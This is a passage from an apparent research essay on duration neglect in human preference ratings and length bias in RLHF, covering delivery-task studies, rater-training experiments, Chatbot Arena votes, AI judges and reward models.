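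The screen layout may also affect ratings. Many video players draw a progress bar of the same width for every clip, much like the cut-off graphs stretched to a fixed width. If the progress bars for two clips used the same time scale, the shorter clip's bar would end early and leave a blank space, as on the graphs with a 50-minute axis. Liersch and McKenzie's results suggest that raters would then give more weight to length. The effect might be smaller than on the graphs, because a progress bar shows only time, while the graphs also showed how bad each moment was.

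The wording of the question may instead lead raters to ignore duration. A rater asked which clip shows better behaviour may reasonably leave length out, just as a patient asked how painful a procedure was may reasonably describe the worst moment. The instruction in the 2017 experiments, to choose the clip in which better things happen, could refer to either the total or the quality. Raters should give duration more weight when asked about a decision, such as which of the two runs they would pay more for. Researchers could also train raters to judge in a particular way.

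A rough calculation suggests that a better display might not be enough. Suppose people score an episode by a weighted average of its mean and its total, as in the earlier worked example, with weight $w$ on the total. An episode with $n$ readings and a mean of $m$ then has the score

$$(1-w)\,m + w\,n\,m = m\,[1 + w(n-1)]$$

In Liersch and McKenzie's second experiment, the ratings for graphs with a 50-minute axis rose from about 39 to about 50 as the number of readings rose from 3 to 7. If ratings are proportional to scores,

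$$\frac{1+6w}{1+2w} = \frac{50}{39}$$

which gives a weight of about 8%. In the worked example, the total needed a weight of about 13% to stop a worthwhile step from getting a negative reward. The estimate is loose: rounding in the published averages allows anything from about 4% to 14%, and the 13% threshold depends on the lengths and qualities in that example. Still, even people who see a display that makes duration easy to use may give it too little weight for a program that adds up rewards.

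The weight people give to duration may not be stable either. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that arbitrary numbers, in some cases taken from a person's social security number, strongly affected how much people first said a product or a simple experience was worth. Their later valuations responded consistently to visible differences in quantity, so their preferences looked settled. Raters could likewise choose longer clips quite consistently without a fixed idea of what an extra second is worth.

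Comparisons between clips of unequal length determine the reward offset. If the screen layout or the wording of the question changes how often raters choose the longer clip, it also changes the offset learned by a program that sums rewards. Two teams could then show the same clips to similar raters, but with different layouts or wording, and end up with one agent that prolongs its episodes and another that ends them early.

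## Human comparisons of agent behaviour

The closest thing to a direct test of how raters treat length comes from the delivery-van task introduced earlier. Knox and colleagues had raters compare short stretches of driving, and in some pairs one drive ended sooner than the other.

### The delivery-task data

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants first learned the rules, which stated every reward in dollars. Each move cost 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick, reaching the destination earned 50, and hitting a sheep cost 50. The participants then drove the van on several practice maps before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. For each pair, they could choose either segment, call the two the same, or say they couldn't tell.

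Participants then took a quiz. The team discarded data from 58 people who scored too low and from another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences, covering 1,245 different pairs. The filter is a reasonable check on attention, but it removed nearly two thirds of the recruits and kept those whose answers agreed best with the lesson. The results therefore come from unusually careful and well-trained raters.

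The choices came in two rounds. In the first, both segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending. A program that summed rewards learned from these choices to drive worse than at random. Knox and colleagues suspected that the choices held no information about the penalty for each move, so they ran a second round to supply it. Some of the new pairs matched a segment that ended the episode with one that didn't. Others were the padded pairs described earlier, in which a drive to the destination or to a sheep was paired with a shorter version of itself.

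The appendix reports 1,437 preferences from the first round and 311 from the second, which add up to 1,748, 64 fewer than the total of 1,812. The second figure is probably the wrong one, because the paper also gives the first round as 79% of the data, which matches 1,437 out of 1,812 and leaves 375 for the second. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a later study by an overlapping team, describes a control group with exactly 375 second-round pairs. Eight people labelled those pairs and 42 labelled the first-round ones, which again makes 50. The first-round counts in the two papers differ by 19, so the match isn't perfect. But if these are the same people, the human evidence on early endings in this dataset comes from about eight raters.

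### How well each model predicted the choices

Knox and colleagues gave each preference model the true rewards, fitted a scale factor to nine tenths of the choices, and tested the model on the rest. The last column of the table converts the average loss into a probability. A model that gave this probability to every choice people actually made would have the same loss.

| Model | Test loss | Equivalent probability |
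|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Fitted linear model | 0.548 | 58% |

None of these models predicts people's comparisons very well, although the losses make them look slightly worse than they are, because even a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.693 when a rater calls two segments the same. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, made no difference to any of the losses.

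The linear model scores a segment by a weighted sum of the value of its starting position, its partial return and the value of its final position. The fitted weights were −0.18, 0.34 and 0.32, respectively. If people judged by partial return alone, the first and last weights would be zero, and if they judged by regret, all three would have the same size. So the raters cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the money it made or lost on the way, but they adjusted for the starting position only about half as much as regret requires.

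These weights imply only a weak preference for the shorter of two otherwise identical drives. If a drive to the destination on ordinary road starts one step earlier, the extra move costs a dollar, which lowers the score by 0.34, but the new starting position is also worth a dollar less, which raises the score by 0.18. The score falls by only 0.16, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the shorter drive 54% of the time, or 58% if the longer drive has two extra moves. A rater who added up the dollars as in the standard formula would choose the shorter drive 73% and 88% of the time, respectively.

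That is an extrapolation, since most of the pairs used to fit the weights had segments of equal length. Knox and colleagues don't report how raters chose in the early-ending pairs, but they published the dataset, so anyone could count those choices. The table shows what to look for when one drive has three steps and the other has only the last of those three, all on ordinary road. The mean includes only real steps.

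| Score | Destination: three steps, one step | Sheep: three steps, one step |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 48, 50 | −52, −50 |
| Mean reward | 16, 50 | −17.3, −50 |
| Peak-end | 50, 50 | −50, −50 |

The drives that end at a sheep are the informative ones. A rater who adds up the rewards prefers the shorter drive, which wastes two dollars less before the crash. A rater who averages the rewards prefers the longer drive, because averaging spreads the crash penalty over three steps. A rater who follows the peak-end rule has no preference. A rater who judges by regret has no preference if the two earlier moves were sensible, and prefers the shorter drive if they weren't. The count would settle little with so few raters, but it would take almost no effort to collect.

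### What the early endings did for the learner

Trained on all 1,812 preferences, programs based on partial return and on regret both learned to drive almost optimally. Knox and colleagues also split the data into smaller training sets. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences per set, the regret-based program reached near-optimal driving more often.

The partial-return program collapsed when the team removed the early-ending pairs. It scored the same when the team removed the whole second round, so removing those pairs alone is enough to cause the collapse.

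People's answers about drives of different lengths fixed the program's collapse, but this doesn't show that people count steps. The collapse came from the learner, and a milder form of it also occurred with simulated raters. The fix doesn't show that raters added up penalties either, because, as explained above, a summing program can also learn a good policy from people who judge by regret.

Even a clear preference for shorter drives would be weak evidence about raters in general, because these people had read that every move costs money, had paid that cost themselves on practice maps and had answered quiz questions about it. Someone who watches a robot walk has no such information about what each step costs.

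### Teaching raters to follow a model

If people don't judge as the program assumes, researchers can change the program or try to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports experiments on the second approach, mostly in the same delivery task. In one experiment, the screen showed each segment's partial return or its regret, without telling raters to use the number. In another, raters learned to calculate one of these quantities, practised on example pairs and received feedback. A variant trained raters on the delivery task, then tested them on a space-themed task with different rewards. The simplest experiment changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some raters saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should favour partial return, and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which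 should favour regret.

The table gives the share of choices that agreed with the intended rule.

| Method | Intended rule | Raters (influenced, control) | Control | Influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
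| Training, new task | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new task | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Raters shifted strongly towards the adding-up rule when they saw the totals or learned to compute them, and somewhat when only the question changed. They shifted less towards the regret rule, partly because the untrained groups already agreed with it more. When the task included tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, neither of two reworded questions reliably moved raters towards the rule it was meant to favour.

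The groups of nine or ten people are small, and the significance tests treat each choice as independent, although each person made about 50. The filtering in the main training experiment was also uneven. The team replaced 9 of 19 people in each of two groups, the control group and the group that learned partial return, but only 1 of 11 in the group that learned regret. The remaining people may therefore have differed in more than their training. Such differences cannot easily explain the large shifts towards partial return, because those shifts recur across three methods.

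Even when raters' choices agreed with the rule they had been taught, the learned reward function could be poor. A program that summed rewards learned poorly from raters trained to sum, because too few of their pairs included an early arrival at the destination, which would have helped reveal what a step is worth. Results improved after the team added 50 simulated comparisons of that kind. The same program did well with the choices of raters trained on regret, even without the extra pairs.

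### Could raters learn to count length?

To total the van's score correctly, people have to count its moves, because each one costs money. Training should therefore carry over to drives of different lengths. In the experiments on training and on the question, 72 of the 500 pairs differed in length because one drive ended early, but the study doesn't analyse these pairs separately.

Outside the delivery task, telling raters to add up the value of each moment is not enough, because the total depends on what counts as zero. The dollar amounts set the zero point for the van, but nothing sets it for a robot that walks passably. One rater may count ten more seconds of passable walking as a small gain and another may count them as a small loss, and both would be following the instruction. Researchers would have to tell raters what to compare each extra second with, such as a robot that stands switched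 off.

The researchers' shortlist of questions included "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?", but they ranked the candidates and chose the wording about immediate outcomes. The rejected question seems better suited to clips of unequal length, because it rules out imagined future behaviour.

Raters may also disagree with the rule they are taught. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people who had learned to choose the higher total rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2, while those who had learned regret rated theirs at 6.3. Weaker agreement is harmless in the delivery task, since the researchers decided what counts as good driving. In a real application, however, the purpose of asking people is to find out what they want, and raters who count seconds only because they were told to may make choices that suit the program but misreport their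 own views.

### Researchers who doubted the sum

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) use the summation assumption but acknowledge that it may be false. Their method learns rewards as a readable set of rules. They point out that the usual formula requires a person to assess every step independently and then add up the assessments accurately, giving each the same weight. They see the formula as mathematically convenient rather than supported by psychological evidence. Their reasons for doubt include the peak-end rule and the risk that people judge what an agent is about to do instead of what it did.

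When Bewley and Lecue had 62 people compare the agents' behaviour, they showed the two videos side by side on an endless loop, with no time limit, so that viewers could review every part. They hoped that this would partly offset the peak-end effect, but they didn't compare this display with videos that play once.

All their episodes had the same length, so looping could not distort a comparison of lengths, but it might when clips are unequal. A 25-step clip plays twice while a 50-step clip plays once, so the viewer sees the same amount of walking on both sides of the screen. Looping also removes the clearest sign that one clip is shorter, which is that it stops first. So although looping weakens the influence of a clip's ending, it could make people neglect duration more.

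With human raters, the learned rewards worked in two of the four tasks, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum. In a maze with food at the end, the agent learned to get most of the way and then had no incentive to continue. Most example runs that reached the last third of the maze went on to reach the food, and the program spread the credit for a good run evenly over its steps, so that whole section earned a high reward. Bewley and Lecue blame the failure on these two causes, so it isn't evidence about how people judge.

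*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) dropped the assumption that steps count independently. It gave the reward model a memory, so the reward for a step can depend on what came before it. In one test task, the reward for standing on a treasure is −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 per step afterwards. The memory can represent a fact about the world, such as whether the agent has picked up a key, or a fact about the viewer, such as a mood caused by earlier events.

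A model of this kind could represent a person who averages, which an ordinary reward function can't. Let $\bar r_{t-1}$ be the mean reward of the first $t-1$ steps. The next step changes the mean by

$$\bar r_t - \bar r_{t-1} = \frac{r_t - \bar r_{t-1}}{t}$$

If the model rewards each step by the amount it changes the running mean, starting from a mean of zero, the rewards add up to the mean of the whole segment. In a steady walk worth 0.1 per step, the first step receives 0.1 and every later step receives 0. An ordinary reward function cannot reproduce this, because it has to give identical steps the same reward.

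Early and colleagues found that their models could accurately recover hidden dependencies between steps, but they labelled whole trajectories with a program to avoid the cost of human labels. Their results therefore show that a model can learn from ratings that aren't sums of independent step scores. How human raters combine steps remains unknown from this work.

### Fixed lengths in current practice

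Work on robots and control tasks still mostly avoids the question of unequal lengths by using equal-length pairs, as in *PAWS*, *UBP2* and *SP3O*. The study on influencing raters also formally assumes equal lengths, and treats an early arrival as a full-length segment with nothing in its last steps.

Knox and colleagues varied segment length in simulation from 1 to 20 steps, but both segments in a pair were always equally long. Longer segments helped the program that summed rewards, most clearly when the simulated raters made no mistakes, but made little difference to the program that used regret. This result supports using longer segments only if people can add up what happens in them as well as the simulated raters did.

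People have compared recordings of unequal length, as in *RoboArena*, but a robot that finishes sooner is usually also better, so length and quality vary together. Using only pairs in which both robots succeeded would come closer to isolating the effect of duration, but the judgments would still reflect both a dislike of waiting and admiration for skilful movement.

### The missing experiment

To find out how raters treat length, a researcher must vary it separately from quality. A simulated walking robot would suit this, because a program can hold its skill constant at any level, from continual stumbling to the best gait the simulator allows. The researcher would cut clips of, say, 5, 10 and 20 seconds from recordings at each skill level, with every clip starting and ending at the same point in the robot's stride. The researcher would also tell raters that the robot switches off when the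 clip ends, so that they have no later behaviour to imagine.

The main comparison is between two clips that show the same skill but differ in length. The table shows how often each kind of rater should choose the longer one.

| How the rater judges | Stumbling | Passable walking | Best possible walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up | Below 50% | Above 50% if worth more than nothing | Above 50% |
| Averages, or follows the peak-end rule | 50% | 50% | 50% |
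| Judges by regret | Below 50% | Below 50% | 50% |
| Likes longer clips regardless | Above 50% | Above 50% | Above 50% |

The experiment needs bad clips as well as good ones. With good clips alone, a rater who sums reward over a clip looks the same as one who simply likes longer videos, perhaps because they contain more information. Including several levels of skill between stumbling and the best gait would be even more useful. Raters who sum should prefer the shorter clip below some level of skill and the longer clip above it. They assign zero reward at that level, so the experiment would measure the reward offset directly. Raters who average would have no such level, because their preference for the longer clip would not change with skill.

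Other pairs should compare a longer, clumsier walk with a shorter, better one. They would show how much extra length makes up for a given loss of quality, and so how much weight raters put on the total. In the worked example above, that weight had to be about 13% to keep the sign of a worthwhile step right. A result close to 50% in the main comparison could come from a weight above or below 13%, so finding only that people "mostly ignore length" would not be enough.

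The robot's steady stumbling may become more unpleasant to watch over time, as the disturbing films did. A separate group should therefore rate the robot from moment to moment, to show whether the ratings fall towards the end of the long clips. The people choosing between clips shouldn't do this, because Ariely found that giving moment-to-moment ratings reduced the effect of duration.

The experiment also needs single clips, because a pair draws attention to the difference in length. Some raters would see and score only one clip, and the researcher would compare the scores of people who saw different lengths. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations at a 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 175 people per group. For the pairs, about 200 people making one choice each would be enough to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split.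 Raters could then label more pairs, and the researcher could compare their first choices with their later ones to see whether practice makes them give length more weight.

Groups of raters should differ in whether their clips loop or play once, and in whether they are asked which behaviour is better or which run they would rather have. Finally, the researcher could fit summed and averaged rewards to the same choices and use them to train robots that can switch themselves off. The predicted error would be visible if a robot walked passably and then switched itself off, even though its raters thought passable walking was worth having.

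## Length preferences in feedback on language models

Nobody has run that experiment with robots, but people often compare texts of unequal length. If they ignored length, they would choose the longer of two equally good answers about half the time. In most collections of feedback on language models, they choose the longer answer more than half the time, which seems to contradict duration neglect.

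Researchers find length bias in people's choices, in the choices of AI judges (language models asked to pick the better of two answers) and in the scores of reward models fitted to such choices. A result about one of these may not hold for the others, since an AI judge or a reward model can have a stronger or weaker length bias than people.

### What people choose

Some of the earliest measurements come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The team hired people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts and trained language models on their choices. The models' summaries were longer than the human-written reference summaries. To estimate how much the extra length helped, the team predicted each choice from the sources of the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then set the ratio to one to represent equal lengths. The preference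 for the models over the human writers fell by about 5 percentage points, and the largest model still won about 65% of the time.

Summaries from different sources can differ in the writer's skill as well as in length, so the team also examined pairs that a single model had written. In these pairs, people chose the longer summary 54% to 57% of the time for Reddit posts and 62% of the time for news articles.

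Extra text also seemed to raise ratings less when summaries were already long. People rated news summaries from 1 to 7, and the team estimated how much another 100 characters would add to the rating. The estimates ranged from 0.3 to 1.28 points for the six sources whose summaries averaged under 180 characters, and from 0.14 to 0.37 points for the four whose summaries averaged 300 or more.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, counted how often the longer answer was preferred in three public datasets. It was preferred 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where people compared long answers to general questions, and 59.6% of the time in a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes decided which answer counted as better. The share was highest, at 63.1%, in a set of conversations called RLCD, but no person chose between those answers. A language model wrote both,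 and it wrote the worse one under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", so the 63.1% reflects how a language model writes when told to be unhelpful.

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors read two chatbots' answers side by side and vote for the better one. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site added length to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the chatbots:

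$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two chatbots, and $z$ is the difference between the answers' lengths divided by their sum, then normalized. The coefficient $\gamma$ was 0.267 when length was the only style feature in the model and 0.249 when the model also included headers, lists and bold text, whose coefficients were all about 0.03 or less. If $z$ is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of the votes between equally strong chatbots. This mild preference matters when the ranking is close. Correcting for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 15th.

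Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the lengths makes 20 tokens against 40 a large difference and 500 against 520 a negligible one. A person who added up a fixed value for every token would treat the two pairs alike, because the longer answer has 20 extra tokens in both. LMSYS assumed that the relative difference matters, so the coefficient is not evidence that voters add up value in this way. LMSYS also warns that the analysis is observational. A step-by-step explanation, for example, may be both longer and more often right. Arena repeated the warning when it added the sentiment of answers to the correction. Such corrections have become common. Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which gives rankings as of September 2025, controls for length, formatting and loading time.

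The largest effect appeared when researchers varied length deliberately. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 answer 805 questions briefly, in detail, or with no instruction about length. Twenty-five people with expertise in language models compared the answers. Against answers given without a length instruction, the brief answers won 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6%.

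However, telling a model to be brief removes content as well as words. When Hu and colleagues compared the brief answers with others in the same 200-word range, the brief answers still won only 29.6% of the time. For two other language models, matching lengths hardly changed the brief answers' win rate, which went from 5.7% to 7.2% for one and from 9.2% to 8.6% for the other. Answers in the same range could still differ somewhat in length, and the other two models were weaker than GPT-4, but the results suggest that brevity was not the only reason people disliked the brief answers.

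People do choose shorter answers when those answers are better. The shorter answer won 44% of the WebGPT comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, and other people compared each edit with the original without knowing which was which. The edited version won 89% of the time when it was longer and 76% of the time when it was shorter. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, people chose a concise answer over one of more than 500 words.

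### What AI judges choose

GPT-4, acting as a judge, chose the long answer about the tweet. Hu and colleagues explain such choices by splitting the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers features such as correctness, consistency and politeness, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They measured it with conditional entropy, a statistic that rises with new material but not with repetition.

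To test the split, they had the judge compare ordinary answers with altered ones. Repeating an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the repeated versions won less than half the time. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details did much worse than the ordinary ones, even though the team kept the information mass about equal. Detailed answers contained more information than brief ones and won more often.

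In another test, GPT-4 wrote answers within set word limits, and the judge compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Average length in words | Win rate against the ordinary answer |
|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 67.0% |

Each increase in length helped less than the one before, and the last one hurt. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent. Their measure of information does not distinguish useful facts from useless ones, so it can't show whether the judge, GPT-4, rewarded useful content. GPT-4 also wrote the answers it judged.

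Singhal and colleagues found further evidence that AI judges respond to more than length. They trained a language model with a reward that depended only on how close its answers came to a target length. On the WebGPT questions, a panel of automated judges preferred its answers to the untrained model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained on a real reward model. When the researchers instead took the longest of eight answers from the untrained model, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time. These answers averaged 141 tokens, while the length-trained model's averaged 118, so training for length had evidently changed the answers in other ways too.

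It is less clear whether AI judges favour length more than people do. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimated what an AI judge would have chosen had both answers been equally long. This adjustment raised the rank correlation between the judge's ranking of chatbots and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge had given length too much weight. In Hu and colleagues' data, however, the judge was slightly more favourable than people to both brief answers (16.0% against 10.8%) and detailed ones (65.8% against 61.6%).

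### What reward models score

Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model to each of their three datasets, generated eight answers to each question and correlated answer length with reward. The average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. When they trained a language model on the WebGPT rewards, its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. Only 2% of the gain in reward came from improvement among answers of similar length.

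Hu and colleagues scored brief, ordinary and detailed answers with ten widely used reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the brief ones the lowest.

Some newer reward models look neutral on one test but not on another. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested three of them on RewardBench and RM-Bench. RewardBench is a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and RM-Bench rewrites the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The table shows how often each model gave the better answer the higher score.

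| Reward model | RewardBench, better answer longer | RewardBench, better answer shorter | RM-Bench, style favours better answer | RM-Bench, style favours worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| GRM | 89.9% | 89.3% | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| INF | 96.7% | 95.7% | 92.8% | 52.4% |

GRM and INF did almost equally well on RewardBench whether the better answer was longer or shorter, but their accuracy fell to about chance on RM-Bench when the worse answer had the more elaborate style. RewardBench pairs may contain other clues that make the better answer easy to recognise. RM-Bench changes formatting along with length, so length may not account for the whole drop.

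Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, isolated the effect of length more cleanly. For school mathematics problems, they generated a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a wordier version of the correct answer that averaged 477. A reward model that scores only correctness should rate the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is the short version or the wordy one.

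None of the five reward models did so. An older one, built on the language model DeBERTa, performed at chance when the answers had similar lengths but usually gave the correct answer the higher score when that answer was wordy. Several newer models did the opposite, penalising the wordy version so much that they more often scored a wrong answer above it. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think the selection went too far. Correcting for length can have other side effects. In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a length penalty made a language model overconfident and less accurate.

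"Length bias" in a reward model no longer reliably means a bias towards long answers. Because developers now choose data to counteract that bias, the scores of recent reward models are weak evidence of what people would choose on their own.

### Four explanations

People may favour longer answers because they add up the useful content, or because they treat length as a sign of effort or quality. Better answers may also be longer for some other reason, such as a stronger chatbot writing more. Finally, people may have only a weak preference for length, which reward models exaggerate. These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different results when a researcher lengthens an answer that is already correct.

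| Explanation | New and relevant facts added | Fluent padding added |
|---|---|---|
| Raters add up useful content | People choose it more often | No gain |
| Length is a sign of effort or quality | People choose it more often | A gain, mainly among raters who can't check the content |
| Better answers happen to be longer | Little gain | No gain |
| The reward model exaggerates | The reward rises more than people's choices justify | The reward rises and people's choices hardly change |

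### Useful content or a sign of effort

Several results fit the idea that raters value content. Stiennon and colleagues found that their trained models' biggest advantage was in coverage, the share of a post's important information that a summary includes. The averages they report for edited summaries also imply that people who set out to improve a summary made it longer about three quarters of the time. The shrinking value of extra characters fits too, because a good short summary already includes the most important information.

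The AI judge rejected copied and rambling answers, which is further evidence that content drives preferences more than length itself, but only for AI judges. An answer made of three identical copies is also so odd that a judge might reject it and still favor longer answers in ordinary cases. Padding that reads naturally would be a better test.

A rater who can't tell whether an answer is right may still see that it looks thorough. The DeBERTa reward model behaved similarly. It did not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it scored the correct ones higher once they had been lengthened. Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT reward model may have had the same weakness, because it had learned little apart from length that helped it predict people's choices. Its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% when the researchers balanced the training data so that longer and shorter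 answers won equally often.

A researcher could test whether people do the same by showing padded and unpadded versions of an answer to experts and to people who know nothing about the subject. If raters treat length as a sign of quality, padding should raise ratings mainly among the non-experts. Telling raters that the writers had to meet a fixed word count should also weaken the effect of padding, because length would no longer indicate effort. Neither the padding nor the information about the word count should affect raters who simply count useful facts.

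### Better answers that happen to be longer

If stronger chatbots tend to write longer answers, length will predict votes even when no voter cares about it. ascl1u, a blogger who analysed Chatbot Arena votes, found that the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 when the two chatbots were closely matched. A single blog post is weak evidence, but we would expect this drop if much of the apparent effect of length came from differences in chatbot strength.

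Differences in overall strength between models can't fully explain the preference for longer responses. LMSYS still found an effect of length after accounting for each chatbot's strength, and Stiennon and colleagues found a preference for longer summaries when one model had written both. But a single model also writes better on some attempts than on others. It might leave out an important point in one summary and include it in the next, making the second both longer and better.

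In that case, people add up useful content and better answers are longer, so the two explanations are similar, but they still differ about material that the answer doesn't need. Suppose an answer is long because it includes the calculation that made its final figure correct. If a researcher cuts the calculation, people who care only about the figure should like the answer just as much, while people who value the calculation as content should like it less. Fein and colleagues did something similar with reward models, varying length while holding correctness fixed. A version of their experiment with human raters would separate people's responses to wordiness and correctness.

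### Does the reward model exaggerate?

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, conclude from Singhal and colleagues' figures that reward models turn a mild imbalance in the data into a strong link between length and reward. But the imbalance is a share of choices and the link is a correlation, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. If length and reward follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the longer of two answers gets the higher reward with probability

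$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

For WebGPT, with a correlation of 0.72, this is 76%, whereas people chose the longer answer in 56% of comparisons. The corresponding figures are 69% and 60% for Stack Exchange, and 73% and 63% for RLCD.

Part of this difference could arise without any exaggeration, because people's choices are noisy and a reward model's scores are not. Suppose that on every pair each rater picks the answer most people would favour with the same probability. If two raters agree on a share $A$ of pairs and choose the longer answer on a share $L$, then the share of pairs in which most people would favour the longer answer is

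$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{L - \frac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{2A - 1}}$$

If WebGPT's raters agreed with one another 70% of the time, which is typical of the raters in Stiennon and colleagues' study, correcting for noise raises the 56% to 59%. Noise therefore explains only a small part of the gap to 76%. The comparison is rough because the correlation comes from newly generated answers rather than from the pairs people judged.

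Stiennon and colleagues' data allow a better comparison because their raters and reward model judged summaries from the same sources. The table shows their published figures with the correction applied.

| Source of both summaries | People chose the longer | Agreement between people | Corrected for noise | Reward model scored the longer higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, Reddit | 54.4% | 68.6% | 57% | 54.3% |
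| Larger model, Reddit | 56.9% | 70.8% | 61% | 60.3% |
| Larger model trained on feedback, Reddit | 55.8% | 60.4% | 63% | 59.8% |
| Larger model, news | 62.4% | 66.9% | 71% | 64.7% |

The reward model's preference for longer summaries does not exceed the corrected figure for people in any row. The correction is uncertain, particularly in the third row, where the agreement figure has a standard error of nearly 6 points. Still, these data do not suggest that fitting a reward model must exaggerate the raters' preference. This may be partly because the team trained its raters and checked their work, and because the summaries in its Reddit data varied little in length.

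The same reward model did less well on the edited summaries. It matched people when an improvement made the summary longer, choosing the edit 89% of the time. When an improvement made the summary shorter, it chose the edit only 66% of the time, compared with 76% for people. A reward model can therefore choose the longer text as often as people do and still make mistakes when the better text is the shorter one.

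Singhal and colleagues suggest how exaggeration arises. Their reward models learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer, even when they were wrong. Length is an easy pattern to learn, so it can dominate the scores when the data contain few other clear patterns. The effect can persist even in balanced data. After the researchers balanced the lengths in RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

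More recent votes suggest the same thing. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test set from a collection of about 140,000 Arena votes, using pairs in which style conflicts with the vote. Five reward models scored the chosen answer higher in only 20% to 51% of these pairs. The low figures show that style strongly affects the scores. But choosing pairs by a single person's vote also picks out unusual votes, so a reward model that matched the majority perfectly would still do worse here than on ordinary pairs. To measure exaggeration properly, researchers would need to have several people vote on every pair and compare the reward model with the majority.

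The evidence suggests that people modestly prefer longer text, mostly because of its content, and that reward models sometimes magnify this preference. The evidence is weakest on whether people also use length itself as a sign of quality, because the experiments that varied length and held content fixed tested AI judges and reward models rather than people.

### Why an answer is not an episode

Connecting this evidence to duration neglect requires treating an answer as an episode and its words as moments, but the comparison fails in several ways.

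A second paragraph normally contains something new, whereas a second minute of steady walking resembles the first. Repeated text is the nearest equivalent to the longer clip, but it is not a good match because a robot that keeps walking gets further, while a repeated paragraph adds no information. Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward models' scores for a post's title with their scores for the same title written twice. The larger model scored the single title higher only 58% of the time, which is close to chance, and the smaller model did so 85% of the time. These results don't show how a person would judge a longer clip of a robot walking.

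Readers can also skim an answer, skip to the end or return to a sentence, so they rely less on memory than the patients and film viewers did. They can see at a glance which of two answers is longer. Two texts side by side in the same type resemble the bar graphs on a common time axis, and people gave duration more weight when they saw those graphs than when they saw lists of numbers.

A program that sums the rewards of a robot's steps could favour longer trajectories because every step adds a positive reward. A reward model for text usually gives the whole answer a single score, so a bias towards long answers doesn't arise this way.

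Finally, reading time is the real duration of the rater's experience. Raters who took it fully into account would have a reason to prefer the shorter answer when the longer one added little, so raters who ignored it and judged only the content would choose the longer one more readily. Duration neglect could therefore contribute to length bias rather than contradict it. Nobody seems to have tested this, but an easy test would be to show raters how long they spent on each answer before they choose. If they had been neglecting reading time, this should make them favour shorter answers.

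### What length bias says about duration neglect

Length bias is therefore weak evidence for either side. It shows that people can respond to amount when more is useful and the difference is easy to see, which Kahneman and his critics already agreed on. Longer answers differ from shorter ones in much more than duration, so a preference for them does not show that people add up the moments of an experience. The strongest length bias appears in reward models, whose scores are not direct evidence of how people judge.

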